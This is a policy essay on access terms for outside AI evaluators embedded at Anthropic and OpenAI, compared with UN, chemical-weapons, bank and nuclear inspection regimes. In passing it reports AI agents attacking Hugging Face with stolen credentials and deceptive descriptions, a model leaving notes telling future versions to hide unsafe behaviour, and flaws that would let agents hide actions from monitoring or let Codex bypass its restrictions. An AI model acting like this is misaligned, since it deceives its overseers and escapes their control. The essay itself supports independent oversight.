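Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM's chairman chose the inspectors. Many were on loan from governments that kept paying their salaries.

Iraq tried to remove some inspectors anyway. On 29 October 1997 it announced it would no longer accept Americans on UNSCOM's inspection teams, and on 13 November it expelled the Americans already there. UNSCOM pulled out most of its other inspectors in protest, and the teams returned about a week later after Russia mediated. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, and accused him of spying.

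Iraq's complaints were self-serving, since it had hidden a biological weapons programme from UNSCOM until 1995 and had good reason to want the most persistent inspectors gone. But early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had exploited the inspections. According to The Washington Post, US intelligence had used equipment concealed in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system to listen to Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge. This showed that a host can obstruct an examination and still be right that information is leaking from it. It didn't show that the inspectors Iraq had expelled were spies, and banning a whole nationality was a crude response.

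The Security Council changed how it staffed inspections when it replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Under Resolution 1284, the new body's staff would be international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government.

AI developers could be similarly suspicious of an evaluator's ties to a competitor. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and there is no public evidence that it has passed anything from one company to another. But OpenAI could reasonably ask about those links before it lets METR's staff in. If a developer can learn of such ties in advance and object to a particular person, it has less excuse to remove a whole team later.

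### Bank examiners

US law gives bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compared METR's team, powers that no AI evaluator has. Under the National Bank Act they may examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and a separate statute makes it a crime to obstruct them. The bank does not select or dismiss its examiners. It can appeal their conclusions within the examiners' agency, and Congress has required regulators to protect banks from retaliation for appealing.

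Congress also imposed a cooling-off period on senior examiners in 2004, after an examiner went to work for Riggs Bank, which he had supervised. A senior examiner who has worked on a bank for at least two of her last twelve months in the job may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving.

The rule has a gap, because an examiner who is barred from working for a bank can still join a firm that advises it. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who was barred from working for a smaller bank he had supervised. Goldman was advising that bank, and he used confidential Fed documents about it that he got from a former colleague. Goldman paid New York's financial regulator $50 million over the case. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover jobs with the developer, consulting work and the purchase of an evaluator's firm.

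Banks can also influence their examiners without the power to remove them. Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman, concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding and that she was dismissed because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her account and said it had dismissed her for poor performance.

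Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. In September 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings, in which her colleagues discuss a Goldman deal that troubles them and then treat the bank gently when they meet with it. Neither the recordings nor the courts established why she lost her job. The courts dismissed her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation.

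There is better evidence that the problem went beyond Segarra. In 2009, before she arrived, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He interviewed its staff and described a culture of deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the industry it supervises.

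If Segarra's account is right, her own employer removed her to avoid conflict with the bank. An evaluation group could do the same. METR can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it, so a manager at METR might quietly reassign a researcher who annoys Anthropic. A rule that limits only the developer's power to remove people would not prevent this. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also calls for protection from retaliation, and evaluators may need that protection from their own organisations too.

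### A removal rule for AI evaluators

A developer has to be able to stop a leak within minutes, but deciding whether to remove an evaluator can take several days. A sensible rule would therefore let the developer suspend an evaluator at once but have someone else decide on permanent removal, such as an arbitrator both sides named in advance. The contract would list the grounds, for instance copying protected files, sharing a password or hiding a job with a competitor.

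Suppose an evaluator copies a folder of training documents to a private drive. The company cuts off her account that afternoon and sends the evidence to her organisation and the arbitrator, who confirms the removal. Suppose instead that she asks five engineers why the company skipped a safety test, and a manager complains that she is disruptive. Being disruptive is not on the list of grounds for removal, so she keeps her access. If she asks for documents outside the agreed scope, the company can refuse the request without removing her.

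The evaluators' organisation would choose the replacement, as the IAEA does. The developer would have a fixed time to object, perhaps ten days, after which it would be taken to have consented. The rest of the team would keep working in the meantime, and the suspended evaluator could still contribute to the report. The organisation would also have to tell the arbitrator if it withdrew one of its own people early. The final report would include the number of people the developer had refused or removed, so that repeated objections to experienced researchers would be public.

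This is stricter on the developer than Article 9 is on a state, so a developer that suspects an evaluator but cannot prove anything might have to let her back in after the suspension. It could reduce that risk by checking evaluators carefully before they arrive, when an objection disrupts the work least and can't be a reaction to anything they have found.

A developer could still get around the rule by ending the whole arrangement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants a law requiring outside evaluation. Until one passes, evaluators could ask for a notice period of perhaps 60 days, with the right to keep working and to publish the developer's reasons for ending the arrangement.

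## What current agreements let evaluators enter, open and ask

Anthropic gives METR's six researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, with a few named exceptions. OpenAI starts with a question for each assessor to answer, then provides the models, records and staff it thinks the question requires. An evaluator who finds something odd in a document can probably ask about it at Anthropic, but at OpenAI she may first have to show that it falls within her assignment.

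Neither company appears to have published the contracts. The public knows their terms from announcements by the companies and evaluators, and from the parts that journalists and bloggers have quoted. Some details are missing, and a few accounts conflict.

### Two days that became six

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited outsiders in for a short visit with a narrow task. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They expected to stay two days.

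The visit grew to six days because the team kept reporting what it was missing. In its first report to OpenAI, the team raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and in its second it noted that the transcripts were still incomplete. OpenAI invited the three back each time, and by the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

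The investigation covered seven specific questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI had set. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. A commenter on the LessWrong forum complained that the team behind *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* could not ask how the behaviour arose or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. That criticism of the scope is fair, though OpenAI had not hidden the compromise of its infrastructure and had described it at the Black Hat security conference.

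The team left most of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote in a post quoted by Mother Jones that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

A footnote in METR's report shows how this could mislead. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, used to check the first, suggested that the summary was too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR had no specific evidence that either AI agent was understating the deception on purpose. However, it did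 most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the events it was investigating.

With four months on site, a team could have checked far more of the summaries against the originals, but it still could not have read everything.

The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which overlapped with the August visits, gave two researchers less data but more freedom to explore. They had three weeks' access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and could talk to some of its technical staff. The Straits Times reported that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using it. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. According to METR's list of publications,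 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

These results are decent evidence that a single researcher with good access can find faults that a company has missed. That access has ended, and METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes OpenAI says it made. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

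### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's announcement of 15 October placed METR at the top of a system with three levels of access, as CNA described:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and the evaluators can challenge its redactions in public.
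- In the third, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the system. SecureBio is in the first tier. Its job is to review one chapter of a risk report, which may not require working on site. Anthropic has described its other partnerships as early and more limited, and apparently has not said which tier Accenture's Faculty is in. Faculty's planned work includes attacking models to find weaknesses and checking whether they behave as intended. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

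Anthropic defines METR's access by comparison with that of its own risk assessment teams. This is a better standard than a list of documents because nobody has to predict what the evaluators will need. It is also fairly easy to check, since a METR researcher who cannot open a file can ask someone on the risk team whether they can open it.

But the comparison is limited by what the risk team itself can access. If Anthropic kept a project secret from its risk assessors, METR would not see it either, and Anthropic would not have broken its word. Companies sometimes restrict systems this tightly. In August, OpenAI told METR that the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was off limits to OpenAI's own researchers too.

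Published accounts also disagree about what Anthropic withholds from METR. CNA's fuller report says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture "will remain off limits". An earlier Reuters story that day, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions these categories only as grounds for redaction, as does UA.News, relaying TechCrunch. The difference matters most for architecture, because METR's researchers could use details of a model's design to reach their conclusions without publishing those details, but only if they are allowed to see them.

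METR may itself explain what the desks and laptops have added. It told Reuters that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". It has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews alone do not show what the new arrangements added, because METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025.

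Access this broad can give evaluators more material than they can review. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who thought six people too few, said in Global Security Mag that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training documentation, incident reports and test results, and to miss things as a result. Krell works for a security firm, which might benefit from more demand for audits, but the August review supports his point. METR's team at Anthropic will have to leave most of what it can open unread, so its freedom to choose where to look matters more than the quantity of files.

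### What METR asked for

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, be open about redactions and limits on access, and let evaluators publish promptly.

For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted evaluators to have more access, ideally to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to a passage that Mother Jones quotes. This would include the training code and the simulated environments in which the company trains and tests its models. METR also envisaged a broad survey of misalignment, the ways a developer's models act against its intentions, and wanted to study incidents inside the company.

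The proposal is a useful standard because it ties access to what a job requires. An employee who studies misalignment does not need payroll records, and neither does METR. But that employee can usually rerun an experiment with one condition changed, which shows much more about why a model misbehaved than reading a record of the original run.

### OpenAI's four assignments

In its announcement of 16 November, OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". ITPro quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with the engineers responsible. No assessor automatically gets everything on the list. OpenAI and each assessor decide together what the assignment needs, and the four assignments differ a lot.

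METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. METR can question relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts, along with the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs the experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is meant to be broader than the summer pilot, but OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on its scope.

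Starting with one run is reasonable, since the largest run is likely to produce OpenAI's most capable model. But METR can learn little from it about how often things go wrong elsewhere in the company. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, and METR's assignment does not let it investigate the number.

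Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether a model is aligned after its main training, and judge how good they are and what they miss. It gets selected models, the tests and their results, and documentation for OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It does not yet get information on how test results affect the decision to release a model, which OpenAI intends to provide in the follow-up assessment in 2027. Examining the tests first makes some sense, but even an excellent test does not make a model's release safer if managers release the model whatever the result, and Transluce will not be able to rule that out in its first six weeks.

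Goodfire's terms are the vaguest. Its researchers will have "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems, but the published accounts don't give the number of researchers or the length of their stay. Studying a model's internal activity during training requires about the most sensitive access there is, so Goodfire may well see more of the models than the other three assessors do.

### Apollo's list of people

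Apollo has published more about its agreement than the others. Its six researchers will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer, for example by weakening the controls on later versions of itself. OpenAI has reason to worry about this, having reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

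Apollo will assess four claims, in two stages:

1. Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo has to see what the training rewarded, so it receives code, datasets, training run results, rewards and any available written reasoning. It can also query checkpoints, which may show when an unwanted behavior first appeared. The third claim depends on records of real use inside the company, and a gap in those records would undermine any conclusion that nothing happened.

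OpenAI limits this access to the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Within those limits, it may still withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping it. A record that embarrasses the company may also reveal a training method, and OpenAI could then honestly withhold it to protect intellectual property while also avoiding the embarrassment.

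The agreement also limits whom Apollo can talk to. OpenAI selects the employees who are authorised to speak with the team, and Apollo can suggest names. Suppose an Apollo researcher notices that a monitoring system raised no alerts for nine days in August, and the engineer who maintains it is not on the list. The researcher can ask OpenAI to add her, but no deadline is public, so this may take an afternoon or several weeks. If the engineer offers to explain before then, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before they discuss it in any depth. OpenAI can also decline to provide the records if the nine days fall outside the agreed period.

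Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's researchers as colleagues, so someone in the same position there could walk over to the engineer's desk and ask. The engineer might still be guarded, especially if her manager sits nearby, but METR would not have to tell the company in advance that it was curious about those nine days.

### The arrangements compared

A dash in the table means that neither the announcements nor the press reports on them give the term.

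| Arrangement | Entry | Device | Systems and records | Staff | Duration | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Office space for six | Anthropic laptops | Comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Encouraged to share as with colleagues | No end date announced | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture; accounts differ on whether METR may read these |
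| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | On site, accompanied | OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Three weeks | – |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | On site, by invitation | – | Message board data and about 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI | Staff who answered questions and collected data | Six days | The main model involved; events outside the agreed dates |
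| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people working inside the company | – | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records | Employees authorised by OpenAI | Four months | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; three grounds for withholding |
| METR at OpenAI, training run | – | – | Checkpoints, records of attempts at tasks, monitoring alerts | – | – | Other training runs |
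| Transluce at OpenAI | – | – | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Six weeks | How results affect release decisions, until the follow-up |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers working inside the company | – | "Deep access" to models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | – | – | – |

The devices column suggests that the companies treat the risk of leaks differently. A laptop that never leaves the building is safer than one an evaluator takes home, but she can use it only during the hours and in the rooms that the host allows. METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, but it is not clear whether they may take them off the premises.

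### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but several safety researchers say that the November agreements don't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She probably means Apollo and Transluce, because only OpenAI's descriptions of their assignments mention access to its researchers. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

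Slack matters because people write there without an evaluator in mind. An official document may list technical reasons for postponing a safety test, while the messages from that week show an argument about the release date. An evaluator who reads only the document won't know to ask about the argument. OpenAI has good reasons not to open all of Slack to outsiders, since companies also discuss salaries, lawsuits and future products there. It could still let evaluators read the channels of the teams they are assessing, which would be closer than full access to what a colleague on a neighbouring team can see.

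Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. Tomek Korbak, its former contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's message "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, also dismissed, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised this publicly, and nobody had a good answer, according to a post quoted by thezvi. Both men had seen outside reviews from within OpenAI, and the published terms are consistent with their accounts, though their recent dismissal may have made them judge the company more harshly.

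OpenAI replied by pointing to the lack of standards and its plans to deepen access, and said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company is providing deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Ahmad's point is true and easy to undervalue. Outside testers who can read an unreleased model's reasoning and the rewards that shaped it have far more access than testers had a year earlier. Not every assignment requires unrestricted access to the building, either. Transluce, for example, can judge the quality of a test without seeing the developer's Slack.

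The argument about standards is weaker. "Employee-like" already implies a standard, because OpenAI knows what its own alignment researchers can open and whom they can talk to. METR had published a proposal a month earlier, and Anthropic had put broader terms into practice the day after METR's proposal. A company may reasonably want to begin with short pilots, but OpenAI could have said that it was starting with less access than Altman had promised and when it hoped to provide the rest. Its announcement tied the programme to the White House Accord, which calls only for independent assessment, and did not mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi noticed.

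So the November terms do not amount to employee-like access, and OpenAI nearly concedes this when it refers to "some of the same internal resources". It should be clearer in 2027 whether the company has abandoned the promise or is only slow to keep it. Apollo has said that it needs employee-level access for truly independent scrutiny, but it still calls its pilot an "ambitious first step", as El Observador reported. A real second step would let assessors approach any employee who works on the subject of their assessment and let METR look beyond a single training run.

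The critics' comparison with Anthropic is also somewhat uncertain, because most of what is known about METR's access there comes from Anthropic. METR's own account may turn out to be less favorable.

### Badges, door records and emergencies

The announcements contain a good deal about access to models and records but almost nothing about access to the building. Anthropic has said that METR's team has office space, but apparently not whether its members carry the same badges as staff, which floors those badges open, or whether the badges work at night and on weekends. OpenAI does not appear to have published these details for any of its assessors. An evaluator who can enter only one meeting room is unlikely to overhear that a training run has gone wrong, however much her account lets her open.

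The companies also haven't made public who can read the door records or how long they keep them. If the records show that an evaluator visited the same team three times in the week before a critical report, a manager could guess who had talked to her. The records can also protect her, for instance by proving that she was elsewhere when a document went missing. A company shouldn't publish its floor plans or guard schedules, which would help intruders, but it could safely publish who may read an evaluator's door records, for what reasons, and when it deletes them.

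Emergency procedures matter even more, because serious incidents are a large part of why these arrangements exist. METR's team arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the period it was investigating ended. An embedded evaluator could begin on the first day if someone is required to tell her about an incident. METR is supposed to report on incidents at Anthropic, but there seems to be no public deadline for notifying it, or public rule on whether it may watch the response as it happens. OpenAI's published assignments do not give anyone the general task of investigating new incidents.

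The emergency could also start with the evaluator. On 31 August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a digital key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If someone stole an evaluator's password to a developer's internal systems, the developer would have to shut down her account immediately. It might also shut down her five colleagues' accounts while it investigated, which would stop the evaluation. The published terms set no limit on how many accounts the developer may close and no deadline for restoring them.

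## Escorts and restricted areas

AI developers may assign employees to watch embedded evaluators at work, according to an unnamed person who described this and other measures against leaks to Reuters in October. It is unclear whether an observer would sit with the evaluators all day or only while they view sensitive records, and whether the observer would report to managers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced such a rule since.

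An escort is a host employee or official who accompanies or observes an examiner at work. CNA reported that both outside researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot had an escort on site. They still found serious faults in OpenAI's monitoring, so escorted work can be valuable. But they were mostly looking for faults in software, which an escort's presence doesn't affect. An evaluator who wants to know why a team skipped a safety test has to ask staff, who may not want to answer in front of an escort.

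### What escorts do

At a chemical or nuclear plant, an escort keeps visitors away from physical danger. An AI developer's office has few such dangers, so the reasons for escorts there are to help evaluators find what they need and to protect confidential information. A new evaluator doesn't know which of the company's internal tools holds the record she needs, or who maintains it. A helpful escort could save her several days, which is a lot in a six-week assessment. An escort can also make sure she doesn't photograph a whiteboard covered in training plans, and can vouch for her if someone later accuses her of it.

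An escort can also influence what evaluators examine. In June 1997, Iraqi escorts aboard a UN inspection helicopter tried to physically stop the pilot from flying where the inspectors wanted to go. An escort at an AI company could redirect evaluators more subtly, by telling them that one team is busy this week and another would be happy to talk.

An escort can also cause delay, because an evaluator who isn't allowed to walk around alone has to wait until someone is free. In September 1997, UN inspectors waiting to enter an Iraqi site filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. At an AI company, even a short wait for an escort could give someone time to delete a file.

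An escort's presence can discourage people from speaking openly. An engineer will be careful about criticising her manager if a colleague is listening, and the evaluator may hold back too. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". If the escort reports back, managers also learn what the evaluators suspect before the evaluators have any evidence.

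### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to let inspectors into military bases and chemical factories without giving away unrelated secrets. Under the convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which may take place anywhere on the other's territory. The rules are in an annex to the convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most of the deadlines run from the moment the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, which is usually an airport:

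| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed perimeter of the site or proposes a different one that includes all of it |
| 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The host gives access inside the perimeter, after at most 72 hours of negotiation there |
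| Up to 84 hours more | The inspection takes place, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The host of a secret site can therefore have about five days between learning the location of the inspection and letting inspectors in. Inspectors reach sites the host has already declared under the convention sooner, within 24 hours, and at most kinds of declared site they enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

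Inspectors can work while they wait. From the time they reach the perimeter, they may photograph and log vehicles leaving the site and, within limits, inspect them. They may also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside. These measures make it hard to remove a production line unnoticed. Papers are easier to remove, because the inspectors may not search people or private cars on their way out.

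Inside, the host can use managed access, which means that it may shield sensitive items if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' question. It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and switch off devices that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals listed in the convention, or what they break down into, are present
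- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, instead of seeing all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

The limit on sample analysis lets a company prove that a tank contains no nerve agent without revealing the recipe for the pesticide in it.

Random selection is good at catching widespread cheating but often misses a single hidden room. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may choose 5. If one building hides a weapons laboratory, they have a 25 percent chance of picking it. If four buildings hide one, the chance of picking at least one of them rises to about 72 percent. The host must not know the choice in advance, or it could move the evidence.

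The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional obligations on property and searches permit. It can take measures to protect national security but may not use them to hide a violation. If it covers something or keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what they can't see is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they got and whether it was enough to do their job.

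No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, although several have rehearsed them, so these rules haven't had a real test. Nobody knows how a hostile government would interpret "every reasonable effort" once inspectors arrived. Even so, negotiators who distrusted one another designed the annex carefully, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable.

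### A training record that reveals too much

The same steps could settle a dispute that is likely to come up at AI companies, since developers consider model architecture one of their most valuable secrets. Suppose a company has promised to pause training if a model scores above a certain limit on a test for deception. An evaluator hears that one run exceeded the limit and continued, so she asks for the run's record. It has 400 entries, one for each saved copy of the model, and each entry gives the date, rewards, test scores and details of the model's architecture.

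Under a version of managed access, it could go like this:

1. The evaluator writes down her question, which is whether training continued after the score passed the limit.
2. The company immediately saves a copy of the record that nobody can edit. This replaces the watch on the factory gates.
3. It marks the details it considers sensitive and explains why they don't bear on her question.
4. It hides the architecture in all 400 entries and leaves the dates, rewards and scores visible.
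5. She picks 40 entries at random, and one member of her team, whom the company has cleared in advance, reads them in full to check that the company has hidden only architecture.
6. Her report describes what the company withheld and how this affected her conclusions.

As before, the random check could miss improperly hidden scores. If the company had improperly hidden a score in each of eight entries, the sample would have about a 57 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had hidden only one, the chance would be 10 percent. But she can see the scores in the other entries, so a single missing score would stand out.

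Withholding the architecture is harder when the evaluator needs it to explain a result. Suppose the deception score suddenly improves halfway through the run, and she suspects that a design change let the model do more of its reasoning where the test couldn't read it. Instead of showing her the architecture, the company could confirm only whether the design changed over that period. It could also run an experiment she designs on copies of the model from before and after the improvement, and let her watch. If neither answers the question, the cleared colleague could read the architecture details for those two copies and report only the conclusion.

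OpenAI's agreements include some of this. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work essential to its pilot.

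Public reporting of refusals is a real protection, like the convention's rule on inspection reports. But the published terms don't appear to set deadlines or require OpenAI to offer another way to answer a question when it refuses access to a record. Both would be easy to add. The company could save a protected copy within an hour and propose redactions within a day, and the parties could finish negotiating within the four and a half days that the convention allows for a military base.

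Managed access suits a specific question better than open-ended research. Chemical inspectors arrive with a stated suspicion and must ignore anything clearly unrelated to it. An embedded evaluator often has no suspicion until she has read widely, so if the company made her justify every request, she would miss things she didn't know to ask about.

### Thirteen years at a missile factory's gate

Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's factories for years but saw almost nothing inside. The Americans monitored a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets monitored a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each side could station up to 30 people. Both first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The monitoring continued around the clock until 31 May 2001,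 according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

The inspectors lived and worked outside the gates and could not wander through the factory. They could patrol the perimeter, watch the exits continuously, install their own monitoring equipment and check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. At Magna, the equipment included traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television. The inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site for leisure with their escorts' permission, and the host could send escorts along.

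Votkinsk was harder to monitor because the plant also assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, and both left the plant in closed canisters. The Americans could therefore weigh, measure and X-ray canisters, and open eight a year. Even these narrow rights led to a dispute over how the X-ray machine would operate. During that dispute, in March 1990, Soviet officials sent out several missiles that had not been X-rayed, and the two governments had to negotiate a settlement.

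Each side also had reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because it could expect its own inspectors at the other's plant to be treated the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes equal treatment at the two sites as a significant issue in the first weeks. When the Americans in charge at Votkinsk were back in the United States, they often flew to Magna, Utah, to learn how their own country was treating the Soviet team.

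Gate monitoring worked because a missile is large and has to leave the factory before anyone can use it. An AI model can do harm inside the company that built it, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and its weights can leave over a cable. The equivalent of gate monitoring at an AI company would roughly be testing only released models, which embedded evaluation is supposed to improve on.

### Inspectors who walk around alone

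Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have almost the opposite arrangement. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the rule that governs their access, every nuclear power plant operator in the country must give inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a rent-free office. The suggested size is about 250 square feet (23 square metres). The NRC must approve the space, and it supplies the furniture and communication equipment. The office must be convenient to the plant and have "both visual and acoustic privacy".

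From that office, an inspector can go nearly anywhere in the plant. The operator must provide "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" (NRC, 2014), though the inspector still has to show identification and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. A related rule requires plants to give unescorted access to people the NRC has certified as suitable, so the operator can't delay an inspector with its own security checks.

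Plant employees are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector has arrived or is in the plant, unless the inspector asks them to. Everyone at a plant knows what the resident inspectors look like, but the ban stops a guard from phoning the control room to say that one is on the way. The same ban would be useful at an AI company, because a meeting will go differently if a manager posts a message beforehand that METR is coming.

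The NRC also rotates its resident inspectors and has long limited their stay at one plant to about seven years, because inspectors who work alongside plant staff for long enough may become lenient with them. AI evaluators on short pilots have the opposite problem, since a team that stays for six weeks may leave just as it has learned whom to ask. Rotation will matter more for METR at Anthropic if that arrangement lasts for years.

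Inspectors who can move freely can still miss things. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant had resident inspectors, but the NRC acted after a tip. The inspectors couldn't be in the control room all night, every night, so the NRC also needed staff who knew about the sleeping to be willing to report it.

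### Which model fits AI companies

Escorts make sense for short inspections between rivals. The inspectors may work for a hostile government, and the host has only days to learn whether it can trust them and can't undo the theft of a military secret. The inspectors can accept escorts because their question is narrow enough to answer from the gate or a doorway, and because their own government can retaliate if the host cheats.

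Unescorted access works at nuclear plants because the law restrains both sides. An operator can be fined or lose its licence for blocking an inspector, and an inspector who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a federal crime. Inspectors also stay long enough that escorting them everywhere would be expensive and make little sense.

AI developers meet some of the conditions for each, such as having rivals who would pay for their secrets. But METR has no models of its own to protect and no company that Anthropic could inspect in return, so the host lacks the reciprocal incentive to be fair that existed between Votkinsk and Magna. The evaluators' questions are also often too broad for a doorway inspection to answer.

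The conditions for unescorted access are also only partly met. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, with broad access and no announced end date, and there is no sign that its team is escorted. The OpenAI pilots whose length is public last far longer than a challenge inspection but are short for a residency. No law requires either company to admit evaluators or punishes it for obstructing them. Contracts can protect the company's secrets reasonably well, but if the company obstructs an evaluator, she can do little except complain in public.

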